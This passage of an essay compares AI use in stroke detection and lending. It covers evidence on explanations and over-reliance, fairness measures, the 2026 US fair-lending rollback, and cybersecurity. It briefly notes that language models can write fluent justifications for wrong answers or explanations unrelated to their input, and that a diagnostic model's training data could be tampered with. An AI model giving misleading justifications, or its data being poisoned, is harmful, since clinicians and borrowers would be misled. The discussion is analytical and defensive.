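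On average, the clinicians were wrong by 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with the model's prediction and 14.3 days with the explanation too. The last improvement wasn't statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with explanations. The explanations did make them slightly more confident. The model on its own was wrong by only 9.4 days, so they would have done better to copy it. (Estimating age by eye isn't part of their normal work, which may have made the task unusually hard.)

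*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study closer to the stroke detector, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and a heatmap. Again, only the improvement from adding AI was significant.

Explanations in words may work better. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases each. Some worked alone and others had help from GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. A step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help, and by 7.2 points over a plain answer from the model. A list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons made no significant difference.

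Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. Their data support this less well than the headline figure of 7.2 points suggests. GPT-4 itself got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, instead of 15, and that one case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. When the researchers compared only cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, the step-by-step explanation had no significant advantage, though it kept one in an analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with the step-by-step explanation, about as often as with the plain answer. With the list of five, they followed a wrong top suggestion at least 63% of the time.

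These mixed results are typical. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies with at least 30 clinicians that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations helped in five, made no difference in six and made performance worse in two. In three studies, they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Only two of the review's 45 studies took place in real clinics. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that seem very reassuring, both of which are likely in a stroke unit at night.

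Interpretable models may still be worth using to help developers find faults in advance. Relying on explanations to help a radiologist catch a bad prediction would be risky. In the earlier comparison of two models, explanations had to prevent nearly half of the interpretable model's misses, and heatmaps haven't come close to that.

### When a reviewable explanation replaces regulation

American law nevertheless lets an explanation stand in for regulatory review in some cases. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

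- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. For example, it no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

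The stroke detector analyses images, so it would need FDA authorisation however well its results were explained. A tool that suggests drugs based on a patient's records could qualify for the exemption, even though a wrong drug can also be fatal.

The fourth condition depends on clinicians noticing bad advice when they can see the reasons for it, which the clinicians in Jabbour's study mostly failed to do. Checking whether a patient's kidney results fit a published guideline is much easier than checking a heatmap, so the exemption may be reasonable for simple tools. It is harder to defend for a language model that can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer. Before the maker claims that clinicians can review the advice, a sensible test would be to plant errors in it and count how many they catch.

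### Why American lenders must give reasons

A borrower needs an explanation for a different purpose. As van der Veer and colleagues note, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone a loan. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender must give the main reasons, based on factors it actually used.

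This duty makes it harder for lenders to hide discrimination and gives applicants a chance to correct mistakes. If the notice lists a missed payment that never happened, the applicant can send proof. That matters because the lender's own back-tests can't reveal a wrong refusal. A similar explanation would help a stroke patient much less, because the damage may be permanent by the time anyone reads it.

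The duty also doesn't depend on how much is at stake. A lender must give reasons for refusing a store card as well as a mortgage.

A lender can easily give good reasons if its model adds up points, because it can list the items that lost the applicant the most points. For opaque models, banks often use a method called SHAP. It adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, measures how much each one changes the prediction, and averages those changes for each input.

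Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk of default for most people, including those with either high debts or a new job, but 25% for people with both. SHAP attributes 10 of the extra 20 points to each factor. Paying off the debts would cut the predicted risk to 5%, because the model adds risk only for the combination, but an applicant who sees the SHAP values might expect it to fall only to 15%.

A counterfactual explanation would be more useful here. It states what change would have altered the decision, for example "with lower debts, you would have got the loan". But it wouldn't tell a supervisor how the model treats new employees in general. Even a mathematically correct explanation can therefore serve one purpose well and another badly.

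### What finance professionals want from explanations

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed twenty people who use, build or oversee AI in finance, most of them at European institutions. The researchers asked participants to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain their rankings.

The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions. Some ranked compliance low, but only because they took it for granted. They ranked ease of understanding next, because it determines whether staff will use a system at all. Cost and speed mattered mainly as practical limits, though a tool that took an hour to answer a customer service question would go unused.

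Much of the demand for explanation in finance came from the need to comply with regulation. One interviewee, who certifies AI systems, said that finance is "regulated to death" and that a system without explainability would not get approval. Two others reported that European banking authorities don't allow opaque models for decisions, but the researchers didn't verify this. Another had helped a bank in Asia score customers with an opaque model that used data such as app logins and cash machine visits, and the bank expanded its credit card base by 40%. This case suggests that the demand for explanation depends on the regulator as well as the task.

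Explanations that satisfy data scientists are often unclear to their colleagues. The business team at the Asian bank couldn't understand the developer's SHAP charts, so the developer had to describe in plain language how each factor affected the score. Some firms now use language models for this translation. One interviewee warned that the text they produce may have little to do with the input, so somebody has to check it by hand.

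Evite and colleagues present the study as exploratory and did no statistical analysis of the rankings. The interviewees worked on very different tasks, from credit scoring to searching internal documents, and none of them spoke as a rejected borrower. The study is good evidence of why banks want explanations, but it can't show whether those explanations improve decisions.

### Which explanation for which case

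| Purpose | Stroke detector | Loan model | Cash forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Essential, mostly through tests on different scanners and groups of patients | Essential, and easier with an interpretable model | Useful, though the bank balance reveals most faults |
| Supporting the user | Worth having if a trial shows that it helps radiologists | Useful when a loan officer reviews the application | Useful for deciding what to do about a shortfall |
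| Contesting a decision | Rarely possible in time, but important if a patient comes to harm | Essential, and a legal duty in the US | Rarely relevant |
| Satisfying a supervisor | Evidence of performance matters more | Validators and supervisors need to understand the model | Not needed at an ordinary company |

The hospital should spend its money first on testing whether the stroke detector gets patients faster and better treatment. An explanation that makes radiologists more confident without making them more accurate could do harm. If a patient later sues, investigators will need the scan, the output and the software version more than a heatmap.

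A full explanation is most justified for the loan model, although a wrong refusal usually does less harm than a missed stroke. The model's inputs are named variables, making it interpretable may lose little accuracy, and the applicant can act on the reasons. The lender must choose the level of detail carefully, because explanations can leak information.

Most weeks, the treasurer can manage without an explanation of the cash forecast. But if the forecast for next week suddenly drops by £200,000, knowing that the cause is one customer's unpaid invoice lets the treasurer phone that customer.

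## Should fairness mean the same in a clinic and a bank?

To find out whether a lender refuses some groups too often, somebody has to compare its results between groups, because the reasons it gives one refused applicant can't show this. There are several ways to compare results, and a model can pass one comparison and fail another.

### Three measures that conflict

Suppose a lender's model sorts two groups of 1,000 applicants each into a low-risk and a high-risk band. In group A, 200 people would default, compared with 400 in group B. The lender approves everyone in the low-risk band and refuses everyone else.

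| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low band (approved) | 800, of whom 80 (10%) would default | 400, of whom 40 (10%) would default |
| High band (refused) | 200, of whom 120 (60%) would default | 600, of whom 360 (60%) would default |
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |
| Share of those who would repay that the lender refuses | 10% | 40% |
| Share of those who would default that the lender approves | 40% | 10% |

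The model is fair as measured by calibration within groups, because each band carries the same risk in both groups. It is unfair as measured by equal selection rates, because it approves the two groups at different rates, and by equal error rates, because it is four times as likely to refuse a reliable borrower in group B as one in group A.

A cleverer score wouldn't solve this. Let *p* be the share of a group who would default, *x* the average predicted risk among people who would repay, and *y* the average among people who would default. If the score is calibrated, the predictions for a group add up to its actual number of defaults, so

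(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which means (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*).

Now suppose *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* differs. The equation can hold for both groups only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the model predicts every outcome perfectly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

The proof is about scores, but a lender also has to turn scores into decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that decisions based on calibrated scores can have equal error rates across groups. It demonstrates this on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend.

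In the loan example, the lender could refuse three in thirteen of group A's low-risk applicants at random and approve three in thirteen of group B's high-risk applicants. It would then refuse about 31% of reliable borrowers in each group and approve about 31% of defaulters. But its wrong decisions would rise from 440 to about 615, and it would treat people with the same score differently because of their group.

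### A diagnosis is not a prize

Equal selection rates make little sense for a diagnosis. If strokes are more common among older patients, a good detector should flag a larger share of their scans. Diagnosing one patient correctly also doesn't usually leave another worse off, so a hospital can aim for the best result for every group.

Levelling down means making groups equal by worsening results for the better-served group without helping the other. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell give the example of lung cancer screening. Suppose a model finds 80% of cancers in white patients and 65% in Black patients. Its developers raise the rate for Black patients to 70% but can't raise it further without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. They could still close the gap by lowering the rate for white patients to 70%. The model would then miss another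 100 of every 1,000 white patients with cancer, and no Black patient would be better off.

*Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* argues that deliberately giving one group of patients worse predictions causes ethical and legal problems, though it allows that doing so might be acceptable in other fields. It also points out that some diagnoses may be easier in one group because of anatomy, in which case a gap in performance wouldn't prove that the model was badly built.

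One alternative is minimax fairness, which means choosing the model that does best for its worst-served group. This would favour the improvement from 65% to 70%. It gives no reason to lower the other group's results but doesn't prevent it either, so a hospital should add a rule that no group's results may get worse unless another group's improve.

### Equalising X-ray models

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared nine training methods on two large American collections of chest X-rays to test what happens when developers try to equalise results. One task was to recognise X-rays with no abnormality, so a false positive means telling a sick patient that nothing is wrong.

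An ordinary model showed the same conflict as the loan example. Its calibration didn't differ significantly between Black and white patients, but it wrongly cleared a larger share of sick Black patients than of sick white patients.

For three of the methods, the researchers increased the penalty for unequal error rates. The gaps eventually closed, but only because the models got worse for every group. Whenever a model recognised more healthy patients in a group, it also wrongly labelled more sick ones as healthy. The methods designed to help the worst-served group did no better than showing the model more images from the smaller groups.

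The labels may have caused some of the original gaps. A program had produced the labels from radiologists' reports, and an earlier evaluation had found it surprisingly inaccurate at identifying normal X-rays. If the program made more mistakes with one group's reports, the X-ray model could look unfair even where its predictions were correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a radiologist check 1,200 reports. They advise investigating the cause of a gap before trying to remove it.

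A larger study initially found more encouraging results. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston. The rate at which ordinary models missed disease differed by up to 30% between age groups. Several methods closed such gaps with little loss of overall accuracy, at least on X-rays from the same collection. Models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, as the mathematics would suggest.

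The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from elsewhere. Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate there too, but fairness was less consistent. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Models that retained less information about patients' age, sex or race usually stayed fairer.

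A hospital therefore can't assume that a vendor's fairness results will hold for its own patients.

### Helping the group that lags

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, from March 2025, compared board-certified radiologists with a model that can diagnose many conditions. The model had larger gaps between groups than the radiologists did, and it missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients. This comparison is stronger evidence against using the model than a gap alone would be, because a hospital's alternative is a radiologist, who isn't perfectly fair either.

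*FairGen* (2026) tries to improve results for under-represented groups by generating artificial medical images of them and training on those images. In one comparison, the score for how well a model ranked sick male patients above healthy ones rose from 0.71 to 0.74, much closer to the score for women. Most of the gain in fairness came from improving the lagging group. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (April 2026) reports a similar benefit.

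These results show that a model can be made fairer without becoming worse for anyone. But artificial images can only reflect what the generator learned from real ones, so a group with very few real scans may not gain much. Some privacy methods also hurt small groups most. Yang's findings are a good reason to test any improvement on real patients from other hospitals.

Age, sex and race may not be the most important ways to group patients for comparison. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used an algorithm to search for groups of images that a model handled badly, and found significantly larger gaps than comparisons by demographic group did. A stroke detector, for example, might do worst on people who have had brain surgery, whatever their race. But a search through thousands of possible groups will find some bad results by chance, so developers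 should confirm its findings on new scans.

*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) recommends reporting the results for every group as well as the gap between groups. A gap of zero could mean that a detector finds 95% of strokes in both groups or 60% in both. *One Size Fits None* (2025) adds that a hospital can still use a model with known gaps, since identical performance may be impossible. For example, it could have a second radiologist read scans from the group on which the detector performs worst.

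### When care is scarce

Medicine does ration some care. Moving one scan to the top of a hospital's list delays others, and a kidney can go to only one patient. In these cases, comparisons between groups matter much as they do in lending.

The best-known example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that expensive patients were the ones who needed help.

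American health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Among patients whose scores qualified them automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of those patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

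The algorithm was reasonably well calibrated for cost, so an auditor who checked only its cost predictions could have called it fair. All comparisons of error rates or calibration depend on a recorded outcome, so they can't show that the developer chose the wrong one. The researchers worked with the developer on a version that predicted both health and cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. This required no levelling down, and the programme's places went to sicker people.

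A lender that predicts default can have a milder version of this problem. The same borrower is more likely to default at 30% interest than at 10%, so if the lender has charged one group more in the past, its records will make that group look less reliable than it is.

### Equally accurate loan models

An accurate diagnosis generally helps the patient, whatever the result, but an accurate loan refusal mainly protects the lender, though it may also keep the applicant out of debt. Applicants therefore have a stake in how often lenders approve people like them, so approval rates matter for fairness in lending in a way that diagnosis rates don't in medicine.

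Unlike college applicants, however, credit applicants don't compete for a limited number of places, as commenters quoted in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) pointed out. A lender can usually find the money for another reliable borrower.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages one group without a good enough reason. Cresswell links disparate treatment to procedural fairness, which requires treating everyone alike, and disparate impact to substantive fairness, which aims for comparable outcomes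 even if that takes different treatment.

Courts have traditionally assessed disparate impact in three steps. First, the person suing shows that a practice harms one group disproportionately. The company then shows that the practice serves a legitimate need. Finally, the person suing can point to an alternative that serves the need equally well with less disparity. When the practice is a model, lawyers call this alternative a less discriminatory algorithm.

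Such alternatives often exist because two models can be equally accurate and still make opposite predictions about the same person, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains. In an invented example, two models each approve 5,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 150 borrowers default under each. The first approves 30% of group B and the second 36%, so the second is less discriminatory at no extra cost to the lender.

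A lender can look for a less discriminatory model by training several hundred models with different inputs and settings, discarding those that predict default less well than its current model, and comparing approval rates among the rest. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a better alternative almost always exists when a model has a disparate impact, and that companies should have a duty to search reasonably for it.

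The lender should check the model it chooses on new applicants. With 1,000 test applicants in each group and approval rates near 50%, chance alone typically shifts the measured gap between the groups by about two percentage points. After trying hundreds of models, the lender may pick one whose gap looked small only by chance.

The new model will also refuse some people the old one would have approved. They may feel unfairly treated, although there is no more reason to trust the old model's decision about them than the new one's.

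### The American rollback of 2026

For almost fifty years, Regulation B included an "effects test" for disparate impact. Under the official commentary, a neutral practice with a disproportionately negative effect might be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means couldn't reasonably meet as well. This gave lenders a reason to look for less discriminatory models.

The CFPB removed the test in its rule of 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. The regulation now covers neutral criteria only if a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected trait. A lender that picks postcodes to exclude Black applicants still breaks the rule. But if a model learns the same pattern from old loans, an applicant would have to prove what the people behind it intended.

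The CFPB gives two main reasons. It reads the Act as prohibiting only intentional discrimination, because the text lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it allowed disparate impact claims under housing law. It also worries that lenders who fear such claims will consider race when designing policies, or avoid new policies that could expand credit.

Opponents reply that a 1976 Senate report on the Act expressly allowed courts to consider the effects of a lender's practices. Consumer advocates and state attorneys general told the bureau that the test was especially important for automated credit models, because intent is hard to prove. Some also objected that the bureau gave no examples of lenders using race to avoid liability.

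A search for less discriminatory models compares results by race, so the worry about race has some basis. But a lender can use race to choose between models and then apply the chosen model in the same way to everyone. That is much less intrusive than adding points to an individual's score, and it doesn't force the lender to accept a less accurate model.

Other regulators have followed the bureau. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing such claims.

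But lenders can't ignore disparate impact altogether. According to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act. For car loans and credit cards, they may have to rely on state law. A lender might therefore need to search for a less discriminatory model for mortgages but not for car loans, or only in some states.

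The state rules are also being challenged. Mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes them towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

The federal rule may not last either. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn it, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, and courts don't have to accept the bureau's reading.

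### Race and sex as inputs

An American lender generally can't use race or sex to decide who gets a loan. Age is a partial exception, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets lenders use it in a statistically sound scoring system. Doctors, by contrast, routinely use age and sex to estimate risk, and until recently many also used race.

Many doctors have stopped adjusting kidney test results for race. Laboratories use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. An equation published in 2009 also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine levels than other participants with the same measured kidney function.

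A higher estimate makes the kidneys look healthier. American patients can generally start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate is 20 or lower. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got a result of about 21 and could not yet start.

In 2021 an American task force recommended estimating kidney function with an equation that does not use race. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues had developed one in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021). They compared the estimates with direct measurements, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

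| Equation using creatinine | Typical error for Black patients | Typical error for other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Supporters of the change argue that race is a social category and a crude stand-in for biology. The multiplier gave the same adjustment to everyone recorded as Black, including people of mixed ancestry, and it could delay their treatment. The new equation's errors tend to lead to earlier treatment for Black patients.

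Critics can point out that the typical error in the table is about as large as before for Black patients, but in the opposite direction, and much larger for everyone else. By accuracy alone, this looks like levelling down. An estimate that is too low can also do harm, for example if it leads a doctor to withhold a useful drug or reject a healthy kidney donor.

The choice depends on the size of the error and on which direction of error is worse. Doctors can also avoid much of the conflict by measuring a second substance in the blood, cystatin C, instead of relying on a guess based on race. Inker and colleagues found that an equation using both substances, without race, was more accurate and had smaller differences between groups. Measuring both costs more.

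Lenders could follow the same principle by using better information about a person's income and spending. But leaving out a protected trait doesn't guarantee fairness. If women repay more reliably than men with the same income and debts, a model that ignores sex will overestimate women's risk. Including sex would correct this, but it would also judge each man partly by how other men have repaid. To prevent that, American law bars lenders from using sex, even if this makes their estimates somewhat less accurate, whereas the 2021 kidney equation still includes sex because it improves the estimate.

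Yang and colleagues note that models can infer race from medical images far better than radiologists can. A medical imaging model, such as a stroke detector, may therefore use race even after its developers delete the race column from the data, so they have to test for the effects.

### A forecast with nobody to treat unfairly

The cash forecast may predict one customer's payments less accurately than another's, but neither customer gains or loses anything from the prediction itself.

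This changes if the company uses the forecast to decide whose shifts to cut, which suppliers to pay late or which customers must pay in advance. Suppose the model predicts that small shops in one district will pay late, and the company stops supplying them on credit. It is now using the forecast as a credit model, and reliable shopkeepers in that district lose credit when the model is wrong. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists business credit among the transactions that Regulation B covers, so the company might have legal duties that its treasurer doesn't know about.

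The company should then compare how often it refuses credit to reliable customers in different groups. The old test, which checked whether the forecast total matched the bank balance, would not detect unequal refusal rates, because the total could match even if the model overestimated the risk for one group of shops and underestimated it for another.

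## How security and privacy needs differ between hospitals and financial firms

Once a company uses its cash forecast to decide which shops get credit, the shops have a reason to influence the forecast. A shopkeeper may do this honestly, by paying invoices earlier, or dishonestly, by applying again under another name. Lenders deal with this every day, but radiologists mostly don't, because a hospital's use of new software doesn't change how a stroke looks on a scan.

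### People who adapt to the model

A fraud detector's test results can go out of date quickly. Suppose it catches 80 of 100 fraudulent applications in last year's records. Fraudsters will replace the methods that failed and repeat the ones that worked. Six months later, the detector might catch only 50 of 100 new fraudulent applications, although it would still catch 80 of the 100 in the old records.

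The 3/*n* rule also stops working, because it applies only when failures occur at random. If the detector misses only one kind of application in 1,000, a fraudster who discovers that kind will keep submitting it. A lender therefore needs recent fraud cases and a quick way to change its detector. A hospital can rely on a good test for longer, at least until its scanners or patients change.

Most attackers who target hospitals want money, which they can get by locking up computers or stealing records without touching a diagnostic model. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) compares security incidents in healthcare and finance between October 2024 and November 2025.

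| | Finance and insurance | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3,809 | 1,492 |
| Incidents that exposed data | 1,300 (34%) | 1,438 (96%) |
| Breaches with a financial motive | 98% | 99% |
| Breaches involving insiders | 12% | 19% |
| Breaches that began with a software flaw | 22% | 20% |
| Breaches involving a supplier or other third party | 34% | 32% |

Attackers' motives and methods are very similar in the two industries. The biggest difference is in the share of incidents that exposed data, which may reflect differences in reporting more than in security. American hospitals must report leaks of patient records, and Verizon warns that reporting rules affect comparisons between industries. Healthcare does seem to have a lasting problem with staff mistakes, which have been among its main causes of breaches for as long as Verizon has kept track. The table doesn't count people who lie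 on loan applications, so it leaves out much of what a credit model has to withstand.

### A cancelled scan and a stolen deposit

Cyberattacks on hospitals and financial firms differ much more in the harm they cause than in their motive. In November 2026, a suspected ransomware attack (one that encrypts data until the victim pays) hit the University Hospital of Guadeloupe. The hospital cancelled some operations and imaging tests and suspended radiotherapy, according to *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital* (Antoniuk, 2026). Staff couldn't open electronic records, so they used pen and paper. Emergency care continued.

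An AI stroke detector cannot help if it does not receive the scan. DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026) describes an outage that disrupted image transfers and the routing of emergency patients, though the hospital had not confirmed that ransomware was the cause.

Delays like these can be fatal. After criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals, one hospital trust found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's unexpected death (Claims Journal, 2025). Claims Journal calls it the first death that health officials have publicly linked to a cyberattack.

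A bank can often replace stolen money. International Banker's *Digital Fraud* (2026) notes that people often expect banks to compensate scam victims even when the fraud began elsewhere. Customers can still be harmed while the bank investigates, for example by missing a rent payment. In a hospital, however, a delay in treating a stroke can cause harm that compensation cannot undo.

Finance has a different weakness, which is that a failure at one institution can disrupt many others. BIS, which serves the world's central banks, describes banks and payment systems as among the most heavily targeted and densely connected parts of the economy. A one-day outage of a lender's loan model delays its applicants, while a one-day outage of a payment system may leave thousands of other firms unable to pay their staff.

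An attack on a shared supplier can also affect many hospitals at once. Chase, Coley and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*, mention a ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, a maker of radiotherapy equipment, that affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities. They also warn that tampering with a diagnostic model's training data could cause wrong diagnoses everywhere the model was sold. The paper draws on interviews and published work, and it describes such tampering as a risk without counting real cases.

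### Less time to fix a flaw

AI has mostly helped attackers do familiar work faster. In the Verizon data, the typical attacker sought AI help with 15 known techniques, and less than 2.5% of the malicious software written with AI used rare methods.

Those data stop in November 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a paper from the ESRB, the EU board that monitors risks to the whole financial system, cites a British government test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Models from late 2025 completed 34% of the attack on average, and by spring 2026 the best models could finish it. The board expects the time between the discovery of a flaw and widespread attacks to shrink from weeks to hours.

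Defenders are much slower. Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix critical flaws, up from 32 a year earlier, and fully fixed only 26% of them.

New Zealand's central bank warned in November that AI was leaving banks and insurers less time to fix weaknesses, according to News Wire's *Reserve Bank warns AI is speeding up cyber-attacks on NZ banks* (2026). In early December, Clancy's *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (2026) reported calls for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

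The ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage initially, but defenders to benefit more in the long run because they can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Its prediction about attackers is a judgement, and its scenarios of financial disruption are hypothetical.

### Reasons that help the wrong applicant

Security can conflict with explanation. If a lender tells refused applicants exactly what would have changed the decision, they can fake that change instead of making it.

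The risk that explaining a refusal will help applicants game a lender's model depends on the reason for the refusal. If the reason is high debts, paying them off makes the applicant a safer borrower, so the lender loses nothing by explaining this, even to someone who only wants to beat the model. But if the reason is a short time in the current job and the lender never checks employment dates, applicants who learn the reason can simply lie. Checking the dates is usually a better remedy than withholding the explanation, because a model that works only while applicants don't know what it measures will probably fail eventually.

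American law already allows a compromise. The official commentary to Regulation B lets a lender give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. Such a reason is harder to exploit than a precise target, but less helpful to an honest applicant.

A lender left to itself will tend to explain its refusals too little, because it bears most of the cost of fuller explanations while applicants get most of the benefit. In an invented example, fuller explanations let 60 people a year correct wrong refusals but help ten more fraudsters steal £5,000 each. The cost is £50,000, or about £833 for each corrected refusal. That seems worth paying if the loan is for a car the applicant needs to get to work.

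Fraud checks justify more secrecy than credit checks because people can often change the signs of fraud more easily than their debts. A lender can keep those signs secret and still let people it suspects show that they are innocent.

### Explanations that reveal who was in the data

Explanations can also leak information about people who didn't request them. Cresswell describes how they can make membership inference attacks more successful. One common method, LIME, explains a prediction about a case by fitting a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour on similar inputs. The simple model can differ depending on whether the case was in the training data, which gives an attacker a clue.

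An attacker who works out that someone's record was used to train a hospital's model can learn a diagnosis if the hospital trained it only on people who had had a stroke. The same attack on a bank's model trained on all its borrowers shows that the person once had a loan there. The leak is usually worse in medicine, but lenders are more exposed to it because they send explanations to thousands of strangers, while a hospital shows them to its own radiologists.

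A lender can reduce the risk by explaining a decision only to the person it concerns and limiting repeated requests. It could also add random noise to the explanations, but Cresswell points out that the same case would then get a different explanation each time. An applicant who received two different explanations would have good reason to distrust both.

### When a patch needs a test

A security patch changes software that somebody has already tested, so the software may need testing again. The faster attackers work, the riskier it is to delay the patch for that testing.

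The ESRB describes this dilemma for banks, which must either patch quickly and risk breaking something or test carefully and stay exposed. It cites the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024 as an example of what can go wrong, when a faulty update from a security company crashed computers around the world. Estimates put the cost to America's 500 largest companies alone at more than $5 billion. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, has also warned that faster patching could cause new problems if testing and recovery don't adapt, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

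Hospitals also face pressure to patch quickly. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, an executive at Jefferson Health in Philadelphia said the organization was setting expectations for same-day patching. This will be hard where the equipment is old. A survey of more than 550 healthcare decision-makers, described by SecurityBrief US, suggests that hospitals are adding AI devices to networks that already contain unsupported or unpatchable systems. The survey came from RunSafe Security, which sells protection for such systems.

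Whether a hospital should install a security patch before testing it depends on how a bad patch would fail. If waiting ten days for tests carries a 1% chance of an attack that would stop the hospital's imaging for two weeks, the expected loss from waiting is 0.14 days. An untested patch with a 2% chance of stopping the software for a day has an expected loss of only 0.02 days, so the hospital should install it immediately. But if the patch has a 1% chance of making the detector silently miss strokes for a month, the expected loss is 0.3 days of bad results, and waiting is better.

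The maker can avoid much of this conflict if its model doesn't keep learning after sale. Chase and colleagues note that makers can version such a "locked" model like other software and evaluate it against a fixed set of data. After a patch to the operating system, the maker can run 10,000 stored scans through the old and new versions and compare the outputs. If none differ, the 3/*n* rule suggests that the patch changes fewer than 0.03% of results on similar scans. Nobody has to diagnose the scans again, because the maker is only checking whether the outputs changed.

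A patch that changes the model's outputs needs a proper clinical test, though a maker with an approved plan for model changes may not have to make another submission. A model that keeps learning is harder to protect because its outputs change even without a patch. Chase and colleagues warn that continuous learning may bypass the validation that would have revealed an attack.

### Locking the door on a doctor

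A bank that suspects a stolen password can freeze the account and ask the customer to call. The delay may annoy the customer but usually does little harm. If a hospital radiologist can't log in at night, a stroke patient may have to wait for urgent care.

Hospitals often give staff an emergency override that opens a patient's record at once but logs who used it and why. American health privacy rules require a procedure for getting necessary records in an emergency. Someone has to review the log, because a thief with a nurse's password could also use the override. An override that opens one patient's record is also safer than one that can download thousands.

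Hospitals face the same conflict after an attack. The Guadeloupe hospital planned to check each system for malicious software before restoring it, which Antoniuk reports would take several days. Restoring everything at once would have brought the records back sooner but might have let the attackers back in.

### What privacy costs small groups

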